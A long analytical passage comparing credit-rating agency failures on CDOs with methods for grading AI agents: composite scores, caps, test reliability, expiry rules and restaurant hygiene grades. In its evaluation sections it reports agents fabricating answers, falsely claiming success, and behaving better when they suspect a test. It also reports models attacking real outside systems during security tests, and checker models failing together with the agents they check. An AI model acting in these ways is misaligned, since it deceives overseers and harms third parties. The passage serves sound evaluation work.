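Under the original assumptions, 94 percent of the CDO-squared earns a AAA, although everything in it is rated BBB. Its middle tranche loses half its expected payoff if the bonds' default rate is 10 percent instead of 5. At that rate, the senior tranche of a single pool loses only 0.01 percent of its expected payoff, but it still drops to A because the top grades allow so little loss. The tranche in the last row is perhaps the most worrying. It keeps its AAA when the default rate doubles but falls to B at 12.5 percent, so a stable grade would have given its holder no warning.

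These numbers come from an invented portfolio, but real CDOs had the same weakness. A CDO that buys tranches of mortgage securities pools loans that have already been pooled once. Coval and colleagues cite Moody's figures showing that the share of CDOs backed by other structured products rose from 2.6 percent in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) examined the CDOs that held mostly mortgage securities in *The Credit Rating Crisis*. On average, 70 percent of their holdings were securities backed by home mortgages or home equity loans, and another 19 percent were tranches of CDOs that themselves depended on housing. About 75 percent of these CDOs consisted of mortgages made in 2005 and 2006. Buying from many pools did little to spread the risk when the pools held similar loans made in the same two years.

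Pooling had removed most of the risk from individual borrowers' bad luck. The remaining risk was that the whole economy or housing market would do badly, which is why Coval and colleagues compare senior tranches to catastrophe bonds. A letter grade doesn't indicate when a loss is likely to come. Two AAA securities might have the same small chance of failure, but if one fails only in a crisis, its owner loses money just when everyone else does.

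### What went into the models

The models for mortgage pools depended heavily on house prices. In March 2007 the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what its subprime model assumed. According to the firm's account, quoted by Coval and colleagues, Fitch's staff said the model assumed prices would keep rising by a low to mid single-digit percentage a year, as they had for 50 years. They said the models would "break down completely" if prices fell by 1 to 2 percent for an extended period, and that the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. By July 2008 an index of prices in 20 large US cities had fallen 19 percent in 18 months.

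A mistake in a standard model also spreads to every deal that uses it. *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) examined 531 CDOs backed by corporate loans. In 85 percent of them the average grade of the loans was B, well into junk, yet 71 percent of the value of the securities was AAA. Sixty-three percent of the deals used one of only four combinations of tranches. S&P gave its rating software to the bankers who assembled the deals, so they could see how much AAA debt a structure would support before the rating committee met. Benmelech and Dlugosz suspect that a standard model led everyone toward the same design, though they present this as speculation.

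However, CDOs of corporate loans did much better than CDOs of mortgage securities. In Griffin and Tang's data, 30 percent of the AAA tranches backed by corporate loans had lost that rating by July 2009, compared with 78.6 percent of those backed mainly by mortgage securities. The method was broadly the same for both, which suggests that the inputs and the second round of pooling were the bigger problem.

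The agencies were also short of people and procedures. In 2008, the SEC announced that its staff had found shortcomings at every agency it examined. Corporate Law and Governance's *USA credit rating agencies SEC report* (2008) reports that the agencies had struggled since 2002 with the growing number and complexity of deals, that none had comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs, and that they didn't always document significant parts of the process. In 2011, Senate investigators concluded that Moody's and S&P had too little data on how high-risk mortgages perform and, despite record profits from 2004 to 2007, had put too few resources into rating new products and testing old ratings.

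### AAA tranches larger than the model allowed

Missing documentation matters because the agencies did not always follow their models. Griffin and Tang obtained data from one of the three large agencies, unnamed in their paper, on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. For each deal, they compared the AAA share that the agency's model supported with the share the agency granted. On average, the model supported 63.4 percent and the agency granted 75.5 percent. The difference of 12.1 percentage points came from adjustments the agency made outside the model, 84 percent of which favored the issuer.

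The agencies had always maintained that a committee, not a formula, makes the final rating decision. A committee might reasonably adjust the model's result to give credit for an experienced manager or for insurance on the senior tranche. Griffin and Tang tested such explanations and found that they accounted for very little of the adjustments. The best predictor of a large adjustment was a low result from the model. In the fifth of deals where the model supported the smallest AAA share, 42.6 percent on average, the agency added 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth where it supported the largest share, the agency added essentially nothing. The model's results varied considerably and the adjustments evened them out, which complicates the idea that a boilerplate model produced the uniform deals.

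The published version of the study, Griffin and Tang (2012), reports that deals with larger adjustments suffered more severe downgrades. If the adjustments had reflected real strengths that the model missed, those deals should have held up at least as well as the others. The paper also reports that before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA. Because of the adjustments and the looser default standard together, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB.

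An outsider could find this only because the agency had recorded both the model's result and the final grade. A rater of AI agents could allow the same check by publishing its raw score next to each grade and explaining any difference.

### Slow downgrades, then thousands at once

Rating agencies are supposed to keep monitoring securities after they are sold. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that Moody's downgraded 885 structured finance tranches in 2006, 6,801 in 2007 and 29,545 in the first nine months of 2008, counting only tranches it had already rated at the start of each year. The average downgrade also grew from 2.5 notches in 2006 to 5.6 in 2008. Healthy loans don't usually go bad so quickly in such numbers, so many of these ratings had probably been wrong for some time.

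One reason for the delay is that the agencies did not apply their improved standards to older deals. Griffin and Tang found that from April 2007 most new CDOs met the official AAA standard, while the agency kept using the looser one in its follow-up reports on earlier CDOs. The Senate investigators found that Moody's and S&P similarly revised their models in 2006 but failed to re-evaluate existing securities with them. A buyer in mid-2007 could therefore have held two securities that the same agency had rated AAA under different standards.

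The staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission thought that lowering so many ratings so quickly may itself have shocked financial institutions badly enough to cause solvency and liquidity problems.

*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) tests whether the delay came from the agencies' wish to win the next deal from the banks that paid them. It looks at July 2007 to June 2009, when S&P had hardly any subprime business left to win and a badly damaged reputation to repair. Sales of new subprime bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost nothing after that.

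S&P's ratings stayed too high. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS studied 400 subprime bonds and predicted that 292 of them would lose at least some principal. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 investment grade, including 24 that it rated AAA. By then, insurance against losses on bonds originally rated BBB- cost 85 to 94 percent of their face value up front, so investors expected to lose nearly everything on them. In July, UBS predicted that 257 bonds would lose all their principal, and S&P rated 39 of them investment grade. All 257 eventually became worthless.

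Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to do better, after decades in which S&P could make money without being good at credit analysis. This account is not neutral, because Lucas was a CDO analyst at UBS until 2008 and then worked at Moody's, S&P's main rival. The UBS forecasts also did not keep the bank itself from subprime losses, of which it had recognized $37.4 billion by April 2008. But the bonds did default, and that matters more than who predicted it.

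This explanation is harder to accept in full, because S&P had other motives for delay that did not depend on new subprime deals. Each downgrade was a public admission of a mistake at a time when investors were looking for someone to sue, and S&P still earned fees from the same banks on other products. The first motive has not been ruled out. Lucas disputes the second, arguing that the banks needed S&P's ratings too much to boycott it and had given up on subprime anyway.

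The comparison with Fitch is better evidence for Lucas's view. By December 2007, Fitch had cut its ratings on 815 subprime CDO tranches by an average of 8.4 notches, while S&P had cut its ratings on the same tranches by an average of 1.9. Issuers paid Fitch too, and Lucas considers Fitch's original ratings at least as generous as S&P's. So an agency with much the same incentives could recognize the losses sooner.

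### How much was error and how much was incentive

The agencies' defence was that virtually no one had anticipated the collapse, as S&P's president told Congress in October 2008. Luo, Tang and Wang (2009) give this some support in *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing*. They simulated a richer model of linked defaults and found that the wrong type of model and a short data history could account for part of the mispricing of CDOs. Other failures were plain mistakes, such as a bug in one of Moody's models that, as the agency acknowledged in May 2008, had given AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities.

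But Lucas recalls that in December 2006 the chief economist of UBS predicted a 15 percent fall in home prices. Early in 2007, analysts at JP Morgan calculated that a fall of only 3 percent would cause 36 of 40 BBB- subprime bonds to default. The agencies could have run the same calculation, so their failure to run it, or to act on it, was avoidable, even if it was an honest mistake.

In Griffin and Tang's data on CDOs backed mainly by mortgage securities, the agency rated 79.8 percent of the average deal AAA, and adjustments accounted for 8.1 points of that. If it had followed its model exactly, it would still have rated about 72 percent AAA. Since 78.6 percent of these AAA tranches were later downgraded, removing the adjustments would probably have prevented few of the downgrades. The adjustments for corporate-loan CDOs were about twice as large, at 16 points, yet those deals did far better.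 If favors to issuers were the main cause of the downgrades, the deals with larger adjustments should have done worse.

That estimate is too favorable to the agency if incentives had already influenced the model's inputs. Griffin and Tang checked for this in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* by comparing the assumptions of two teams that used the same model at one agency. The ratings team dealt with the banks and had to bring in business, while the surveillance team monitored the deals afterwards. The comparison covers 355 CDOs on which the surveillance team reported within 180 days of the original rating.

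The surveillance team was more pessimistic. Its estimate of correlation was about 15 percent higher on average, and it graded the underlying assets at least a notch lower in 36.8 percent of the deals and higher in only 9.9 percent. The deals where it had raised the correlation most went on to suffer the worst downgrades, which supports its view. By its figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test, yet the agency doesn't appear to have acted on this. The gap between the teams was already large before 2007, so the subprime collapse can't explain it. The gap also appeared in deals whose pools were complete when the agency rated them.

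This is the best evidence that incentives distorted the ratings, but it also suggests that their effect was limited. The surveillance team had no deals to win, and its assumptions raised the loss that a AAA tranche had to withstand from 32.5 percent of the pool to about 34 percent. Its model still failed to predict most of what was about to happen.

The emails SEC examiners uncovered are better known but weaker evidence. Coval and colleagues quote one in which an analyst worried that the model missed half of a deal's risk and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The email shows that at least one analyst knew about a serious flaw and expected the rating to go ahead. But the examiners had over two million emails to search, so a few damning ones can't show how common that attitude was.

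Most of the failure on mortgage CDOs therefore looks like model error, with incentives making the AAA tranches somewhat larger and the errors slower to come out. Model error and incentives are hard to separate completely, because an agency that profits from every AAA it grants has little reason to look for errors whose correction would shrink those tranches. A rater of AI agents could measure its own bias by copying the two-team comparison. Staff with no contact with developers would rescore a sample of agents using the same method and configuration, and the rater would publish how far the two sets of scores differ.

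## Computing an agent's score and keeping it current

A rater usually tests several things about an agent, such as how well it resists attacks, how reliably it finishes tasks and whether it uses its tools safely. Most raters then combine the results into one number with a weighted average, which lets a high result in one area make up for a low one in another. But an agent that misuses a payment tool isn't safer because it protects private data well.

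### How an average can hide an F

A draft specification for agentic RiskRubric scores, dated March 2026, scores a model from 0 to 100 in four areas, called pillars, with weights of 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15. The weighted average of the four is the agentic composite. The draft then combines the composite with a separate baseline score using the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays closer to the lower of the two numbers. Separately, a gate passes or fails the model.

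Suppose a model scores 55 on tool-use safety, which is an F, and 95 on the other three pillars. Tool-use safety has a weight of 0.30, so:

agentic composite = 0.30 × 55 + 0.70 × 95 = 83

If the baseline score is also 95, then:

combined score = 2 × 83 × 95 / (83 + 95) ≈ 88.6

On the scale for single pillars, 88.6 would be a B. Yet the same model fails the gate.

The harmonic mean makes almost no difference here, since an ordinary average of 83 and 95 would be 89. It penalizes large gaps, but the draft applies it only after the weighted average has closed most of the gap between 55 and 95. Even a model that scored zero on tool-use safety would have a composite of 66.5 and a combined score of about 78. Using a weighted harmonic mean for the four pillars as well would help only a little, lowering the composite in the example from 83 to 78 and the combined score to about 86.

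The gate therefore provides nearly all the protection, but a buyer who sees only the combined score gets none of it. A rater could prevent this by withholding the letter grade from any model that fails the gate.

The Cloud Security Alliance described a different formula in June 2026. According to Catteddu, the second version of RiskRubric has six pillars. Security counts for 20 percent of the score, and transparency, reliability, privacy, safety and excessive agency count for 16 percent each. Catteddu mentions neither a harmonic mean nor a gate. An agent with 55 on excessive agency, the pillar for staying within its assigned scope, and 95 on everything else would score 95 − 0.16 × 40, which is again 88.6. With zero on that pillar, it would still score 79.8.

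The Alliance also plans to adjust the scoring for each type of service, so this pillar may count for more when the Alliance rates agents. But in this example, a pillar score of 55 would bring the total below 80 only if the pillar's weight exceeded 37.5 percent. Setting a minimum score for the pillar would be simpler than raising its weight.

The June documents differ on what the new version will cover. Catteddu lists both agents and MCP servers, while the Cloud Security Alliance's press release from the same day, *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026), lists only MCP servers as new coverage.

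According to the summary of Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), scores under the new method depend on the impact of an attack, its likelihood and how often it succeeds. The success rate is easier to test than a weighted average of pillars because an outsider can check it by repeating the attack. If a rater published the rate for each kind of attack, buyers could test those figures, which they can't do with a total of 88.6.

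### Capping the total after a critical failure

Capping the total is another way to stop good results from hiding a bad one. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), a project from an internship program at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, scores the record of an agent's run in ten modules and takes a weighted average. The total can't exceed 30 if any of three modules scores 29.9 or less: security, tool faithfulness (whether the agent accurately reports what its tools returned) or execution integrity (whether it took the expected steps).

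The cap has a large effect because security has a weight of only 8 percent. An agent that scores 20 on security and 95 on everything else would average 89 without the cap, but the cap lowers its total to 30.

However, if the cap has a sharp threshold, a tiny difference in one score can change the total drastically. If the same agent scored 30 on security, its total would be 89.8, but if it scored 29.9, its total would be 30. Two tests of an unchanged agent could easily differ by a tenth of a point. A rater could instead lower the cap gradually as the security score falls, or repeat the test whenever a result is near the threshold.

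The choice of which modules can cap the total is also hard to follow. A low score on execution integrity can cap it, even though that module has the lowest weight of the ten because Nag and colleagues regard departures from the expected steps as a matter of quality, not outright error. Instruction integrity, which falls to nearly zero when a malicious prompt takes over the agent, shares the highest weight, 15 percent, but can't trigger the cap. An agent with zero on instruction integrity and 95 on every other module would get 81.

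In practice the security module should catch many of the same attacks. But its score is also an average, covering six kinds of attack, so it too can hide serious weaknesses. Suppose an agent scores 100 against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and against false records planted in its memory, but zero against the other four kinds: malicious instructions in a prompt, malicious instructions in something the agent reads, compromised tools and attacks through MCP servers. With the default weights its security score is 40, which is too high to trigger the cap. A separate minimum for each kind of attack would close this gap.

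Hood recommends that a low score on certain dimensions should dominate the total. The draft's examples are provenance (how well someone has established the agent's identity) and attestation (technical evidence about how its software ran). This is a sensible safeguard against impostors, but it does nothing about a properly identified agent with a bad record, so a rater would need to treat low scores for behavior the same way.

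Nag and colleagues tried their method on five models and nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average total at 95.1, GPT-5 averaged 80.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest at 22.6. Nine tasks are far too few to estimate how often any of these models would fail in use. Nag and colleagues say they have not yet calibrated the weights against evidence. They also disclose that one of the five rated models judged all the runs, including its own.

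### Whether a recorded pass deserves belief

No formula can correct for wrong test results. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, checked whether agents had earned the passes a benchmark recorded for them. The benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, sets long professional tasks in 11 fields, and fixed scripts grade the results against experts' reference answers. Five agent configurations attempted 108 of these tasks.

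For each result, Sediqin and colleagues first reran the benchmark's own grading script on the saved output. They then traced the values in the answer to see whether the agent had computed them, read them somewhere or simply typed them in. They also compared the agent's final message with the regraded result, to catch agents that claimed success after failing. Finally, they had the agent repeat the task five times and checked whether its score stayed in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

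All five configurations repeated the same 50 tasks, for which the benchmark had recorded 84 passes in total. Of these, 19 (22.6 percent) cleared all four checks. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 8 of its 20 passes clearing all four, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did worst, with 1 of 13. The samples are too small to rank the agents, but in every configuration most passes failed at least one check.

A pass that fails a check may still be a good result. For instance, a pass counted as a failure if its grading script couldn't run again offline. Leaving those tasks out raises the share of passes that cleared all four checks to 25.7 percent. Some of the checks use an AI judge, but the result depends little on it. Only 34 of the 84 passes cleared both the regrading and the repeated runs, which use fixed rules.

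Agents often produced answers without any visible work. On the 97 tasks whose grading scripts could run offline, the study found 10 such runs by Opus 5 and 49 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In most of them, the answer matched the reference answer but did not appear in anything the agent had read or in the output of any code it had run. The researchers checked all 49 GPT-5.6 Sol cases by hand and confirmed every one.

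That doesn't prove cheating, because a model may have worked out a number internally, although the judge was supposed to clear such answers where the task allowed them. The check also misses some fabrication, since an agent that invents a number and then prints it with a script appears to have computed it. When the researchers planted correct answers in clean runs by having code write them, the check flagged only 2 of 45.

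False claims of success were common too. The study confirmed them in 17 of the 97 runs by Opus 5 and 55 of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, though about half of Sonnet's were milder overstatements, such as reporting that all checks had passed when the agent's own numbers were already too low. This matters for any trust score that counts completed tasks, such as Hashgraph Online's, which uses success rates from marketplaces. If a marketplace relies on agents to report what they finished, an agent that overstates its results will score higher than one that admits to failing. The count should come from the customer or an independent check of the work.

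Repeating a task often changed the result. Over the five runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score moved between bands on 18 percent of the 50 tasks and Sonnet 4.6's on 46 percent. In a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once in five attempts but only 12 every time. A test that runs each task once can't separate the tasks an agent always passes from those it passes only sometimes, but a customer who gives the agent the same job every week will notice. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time has only a 33 percent chance of succeeding five times in a row.

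Recorded passes were also more likely to come from an agent's better runs. When repeated runs disagreed with the recorded result, they tended to score lower than a recorded pass and higher than a recorded failure, as one would expect from luck. The two effects nearly cancel across all tasks, so they don't show up in an overall average.

Running each task five times still gives only a rough measure of stability. In one set of runs, Sonnet's score changed band on 25.3 percent of the 87 tasks. At that rate, about 13 tasks should have changed band in a second set of runs, on 50 tasks drawn at random from the 87, but 23 did (46 percent). A rater that reports stability should therefore say how many times it ran each task, and probably run each more than five times.

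Sediqin and colleagues then applied the same checks to Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. Of 180 passes, 42.2 percent cleared all four checks. The rest failed mainly because their results were unstable, whereas on Agents' Last Exam, regrading and tracing answers had removed the most passes. A rater that ran only the check that mattered most on one benchmark would have missed many of the faulty passes on the other.

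Both benchmarks measure whether agents can do a job. Safety tests have the same weak points, though the rates may well be different. An agent might refuse a harmful request on Monday and comply on Tuesday, or report that it left a file alone after deleting it. RiskRubric's new rules, as Catteddu describes them, require testing firms to keep their raw test records for audit and to produce scores that are stable within "reasonable bounds" when they repeat a test. If auditors also get the grading code, they could apply three of the four checks to those records without running the agent again.

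### Behavior in a test and behavior in use

An accurate test result can still be a poor guide to what an agent does outside the test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

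These cases are awkward for a rater because the same actions would have counted as success in a properly sealed test and raised the agent's score for hacking skill. That score would not have shown whether the agent stops when evidence suggests that a target is real, so a rater has to test that separately.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July, when a Claude model attacked a real software project during one of its tests. The Institute later replayed the scenario and published the results in October. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although when asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. An agent's answers about its own behavior are therefore weak evidence of how it will act, which is a problem for any trust score that relies mainly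 on such answers.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether they have become better behaved or behave better when they suspect a test. A rater could learn more by comparing an agent's failure rate in tests with its failure rate in logs from real use, for the same configuration and similar tasks. If the agent fails much more often in real use, the rater should base the grade on the logs.

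An agent can also pass a safety test because it isn't capable enough to cause harm. AgentAudit has a separate label, "safe by incompetence", for an agent that avoids harm only because it didn't understand the task. Such an agent could easily fail the same test after the developer installs a better model.

### Agents and checkers that fail together

Many developers add a second AI model to check an agent's actions before they take effect, and a rater may want to give credit for this. How much credit it deserves depends on correlation, as with the pooled mortgages. Suppose the agent and the checker each fail on 1 percent of tasks. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 percent. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula for two loans gives:

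0.01² + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0031

That is 0.31 percent, or about 31 times as many joint failures. Over 100,000 tasks, roughly 307 harmful actions would get past the checker instead of 10. The checker still fails on only 1 percent of all tasks, but it fails on about 31 percent of the tasks where the agent fails, which are the tasks where it is needed.

Giving the checker a different underlying model from the agent's may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had guessed at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models,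 which a developer would most want as checkers, had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

The 60 percent figure comes mostly from test questions with fixed answers, so it doesn't translate directly into a correlation between an agent's harmful actions and a checker's mistakes. But it does make zero correlation a poor default assumption. A rater that hasn't measured the correlation should calculate the joint failure rate for a range of values and base the grade on a cautious one.

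If the agent has failed often enough, the rater can collect its real failures, give them to the checker and count how many the checker misses. Errors that researchers invent are a weaker test because they may not resemble the mistakes that the agent and the checker share.

Raters that use AI judges have the same problem. Sediqin and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as their judge and took the majority of three votes. If each vote had a 10 percent chance of error and the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But if the errors came from a misunderstanding that the model repeats every time, all three votes would be wrong together and the error rate would stay at 10 percent. To guard against this, the researchers compared samples of the judge's decisions with those of human annotators, and the two mostly agreed.

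RiskRubric's planned confidence index has a similar weakness. It will depend on how many scanners (testing systems run by its partner firms) contributed to a score. Three scanners with similar prompts and the same AI judge would raise the index without adding much evidence. The Alliance could also publish how often one scanner finds a failure that the others missed. If that almost never happens, the scanners may be agreeing because they all miss the same failures. Testing them with a few attacks designed by someone outside the group would help check this.

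### When a score should lapse

Because an update can change an agent overnight, its score needs an expiry rule. Hood's draft has the most detailed rule among the current proposals. It requires users to ignore any score without a timestamp. The scorer digitally signs the score and timestamp together, so no one can attach a new date to an old score.

The draft also recommends a maximum age, which depends on what the agent wants to do:

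| Action | Recommended maximum age of the score |
|---|---|
| Reading information | 24 hours |
| Running a task with no outside effect | 1 hour |
| Changing outside data or making other transactions | 5 minutes |
| Delegating with elevated authority | 1 minute |
| Purchases and other financial transactions | 30 seconds |

It makes sense to require a newer score for a riskier action. But these limits are only advice, and they don't fit well with the draft's advice that scorers refresh the scores of transacting agents at least every five minutes. If a scorer refreshed only every five minutes, a score would be less than 30 seconds old only a tenth of the time, so a shop that followed the 30-second limit would have to turn down most purchases or ignore the score.

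A more basic problem is that the timestamp records when the score was calculated, not when its evidence was gathered. A scorer could run last month's logs through its formula every 30 seconds and always have a fresh score. The freshness rules also depend only on the score's age, so if a developer replaces an agent's model at noon, a score computed ten seconds earlier would still count as fresh for a purchase, even though all its evidence concerns the old model.

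A sounder rule would tie the score to the configuration and void or renew it when something relevant changes:

| Change | What the old tests no longer show | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Almost anything about the agent's behavior | Void the grade and repeat all tests |
| New tool or data source | Whether attacks can arrive through it, and what the agent might do with it | Suspend the grade for tasks that use it until the rater has tested them |
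| Wider permissions | How much damage a mistake can do | Void the grade until the rater has tested the newly allowed actions |
| New instructions | When the agent refuses, or asks a person first | Repeat a fixed set of tests, and void the grade if the results shift |

A new model version needs a full retest even if it is generally better than the old one. In Sediqin and colleagues' results on Terminal-Bench, the share of passes that cleared all four checks rose from 47.1 percent with Claude Opus 5 to 57.4 percent with Opus 5.5, and from 10.5 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 37.8 percent with GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers treat these rises only as trends because the samples are small. On Agents' Last Exam, however, the newer Opus gave less stable results than the older one, so the old grade would not have been a safe minimum for the new version's stability there.

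When an agent gains new permissions, the rater can withdraw its grade without evidence that the agent has become worse, because the tests covered a system that could do less harm. For example, an email agent that misreads one message in a thousand is a nuisance if it can only write drafts. If its owner then lets it send messages and approve invoices, the same error rate can cost money.

Full retests are expensive. The sample grade B for office agents needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, so a developer that updates its agent every week might never keep a grade for long. One compromise is a provisional grade based on a shorter test. A run of 300 trials without a failure rules out failure rates above about 1 percent, which would catch a serious deterioration but wouldn't be enough to renew the B. The grade should be marked as provisional on the label until the full test is complete.

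The rater also has to find out when an agent has changed. It could require developers to report changes, and it could publish the exact configuration it tested so that customers can compare it with what they are running. These steps won't catch every change, because the underlying model's supplier may alter the model without renaming it. Running a small set of tests every day would help detect such changes, provided the rater keeps the tests private and regularly replaces some of them.

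Even an agent that never changes needs retesting from time to time, since attackers keep finding new methods. The 90-day limit in the sample grade is one possible interval. A rater should shorten it if someone publishes an attack that works against similar agents.

A grade can also go out of date when the rater changes its own method, as happened when Moody's and S&P revised their mortgage models in 2006 without re-evaluating older securities. The second version of RiskRubric will cause a similar problem, because it changes the weights and replaces a pillar. Its rules require each scanner to declare which version of the method it uses, so a careful buyer can see that two grades are not comparable, but the older grade is still out of date. The rater should rescore every agent that still holds a grade and withdraw any grade it cannot rescore.

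## Showing the result: whether a letter informs or misleads

A rater with a sound, current score still has to decide how to show it, and most choose a letter or a single number. Cities that grade restaurants and companies that certify websites made the same choice years ago. Researchers have since studied how customers responded to these marks and whether the marks were trustworthy.

### What a letter offers and what it leaves out

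The Cloud Security Alliance traces RiskRubric to a repeated complaint from security chiefs that engineers were waiting for permission to use new AI models, while the people who had to approve the models were often guessing. A letter grade takes seconds to read, so a buyer can compare dozens of models without reading a test report for each. It also gives developers a reason to improve, since a visible C may cost them sales.

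A letter grade leaves out detail. Two agents with an A may differ widely, because each grade covers a range of scores. One A may rest on 60 tests and another on 3,000. The letter also doesn't show whether the rater was looking for leaked files, lost money or successful attacks.

Structured finance securities that Moody's rated A defaulted about 50 times as often as company debt with the same rating, and bond buyers could not tell the difference from the letter.

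### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Advocates of simple public grades usually point to restaurants. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades in the window. The rule took effect in January 1998, but cities within the county adopted it at different times, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants with and without the requirement in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). They matched inspection scores to tax records of quarterly sales for 13,544 restaurants.

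Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness. These fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the drop in illness in 61 percent of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found. Their study, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and attributed the drop to a large salmonella outbreak that was fading just as Los Angeles introduced its cards. The outbreak had peaked in Southern California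 in 1994 and 1995, and was apparently caused mainly by contamination at one egg ranch.

In 1998, the rate of reported salmonella fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles County and by about 41 percent in neighboring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants. Ho and colleagues then ran the original analysis on the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grade cards in 1998. None had changed its grading policy that year, but the analysis still produced apparent effects of about the same size.

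Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, agreed that the decline in Los Angeles was not significantly different from that in the rest of Southern California, but found that it was still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because salmonella had started to fall before 1998 and Orange County would have had to benefit more from the cards than Los Angeles did.

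The re-analysis leaves open whether grades reduce illness. In a summary of their working paper, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better study designs can't reliably detect even substantial effects, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions. They also didn't re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. So there is decent evidence that customers notice a letter and that scores rise after it appears, but not that fewer people get sick. A developer of AI agents could likewise see sales and test results improve without any drop in failures in use.

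The evidence from New York is more hopeful. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports a study by Firestone and Hedberg, who compared the five years after the city introduced letter grades with the five years before. Salmonella infections fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state. The study covers a longer period than the original one in Los Angeles, but it also compares one place with its surroundings, so a local outbreak or other change could again distort the result.

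### When the grade doesn't predict the next inspection

A diner needs a restaurant's grade to indicate how clean the kitchen is today. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) tested whether grades do this, using more than 700,000 inspections from ten places and focusing on San Diego and New York.

In San Diego, eight of 8,941 graded restaurants had a B and none had a C. An A required a score of at least 90, and 703 restaurants scored exactly 90, while only two scored 89. Some restaurants may have cleaned up just enough to pass, but one inspector told a newspaper in 1980 that whether to give a warning or a B for an 89 was a judgment call.

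The scores behind San Diego's letter grades helped predict how restaurants would score later. A restaurant that scored 95 or more had an 80 percent chance of scoring in that range at its next routine inspection, compared with 47 percent for one that scored below 95. Almost all the restaurants in both groups had an A, so converting scores to letters lost most of what the inspectors had learned.

New York had the opposite problem. A restaurant's score did little to predict its next one, even though the letters appeared to distinguish good kitchens from bad ones, with only about 61 percent of restaurants inspected in a given month receiving an A. A restaurant that scored in the A range had a 37 percent chance of scoring in that range at the first inspection of the next cycle, compared with 20 percent for one that scored in the C range. The previous score explained less than 2 percent of the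 variation in the next one, compared with about a quarter in San Diego.

In New York's restaurant inspections, a lower score is better. A score of 13 or less earns an A, and 28 or more earns a C. One falafel shop in Greenwich Village scored 59, 5, 16, 9, 27 and 26 in successive inspections. Its two best scores came from reinspections, which usually follow within a month of a poor result, so the owner had good reason to be ready. An AI agent's developer would also know roughly when to expect a retest.

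The cutoff between grades affected the scores too. Before letter grading, New York's data contained 1,424 inspections with 13 points, the most allowed for an A, and 1,784 with 14. Afterwards, there were 3,923 with 13 points and 1,416 with 14. Ho can't tell how much of this change came from restaurants improving slightly and how much from lenient inspectors.

Ho suspects that New York's complicated inspection rules led inspectors to score similar kitchens differently. Simpler or more consistent rules may work better. barfblog's *Make it mandatory* describes research from England, Wales and Northern Ireland in which trained inspectors followed a rigorous, consistent procedure. Their hygiene scores were associated with bacterial contamination in food samples from the same businesses.

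A rater of AI agents could fairly easily repeat Ho's test. It would grade a sample of unchanged configurations twice, using fresh test tasks, and publish how often the letter changed. If an A became a C in a third of cases, buyers would know not to choose an A-rated agent over a B-rated one because of the grade alone.

People may also read more into a letter than it measures. *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception* (Kang, 2015) examines diners' ratings of New York restaurants. Restaurants with an A had higher ratings for food, decor and service, and these ratings were more strongly associated with the letter than with the underlying hygiene score. That stronger association is hard to explain just by well-run restaurants being better at everything. A buyer could make the same mistake by assuming that an agent with an A for resisting attacks is also accurate and good with money.

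### A seal that was more common on worse websites

A website seal could be worse than useless. TRUSTe was the best-known of several organizations that certified websites' privacy practices. It charged the sites it certified and let them show its seal on their registration and checkout pages.

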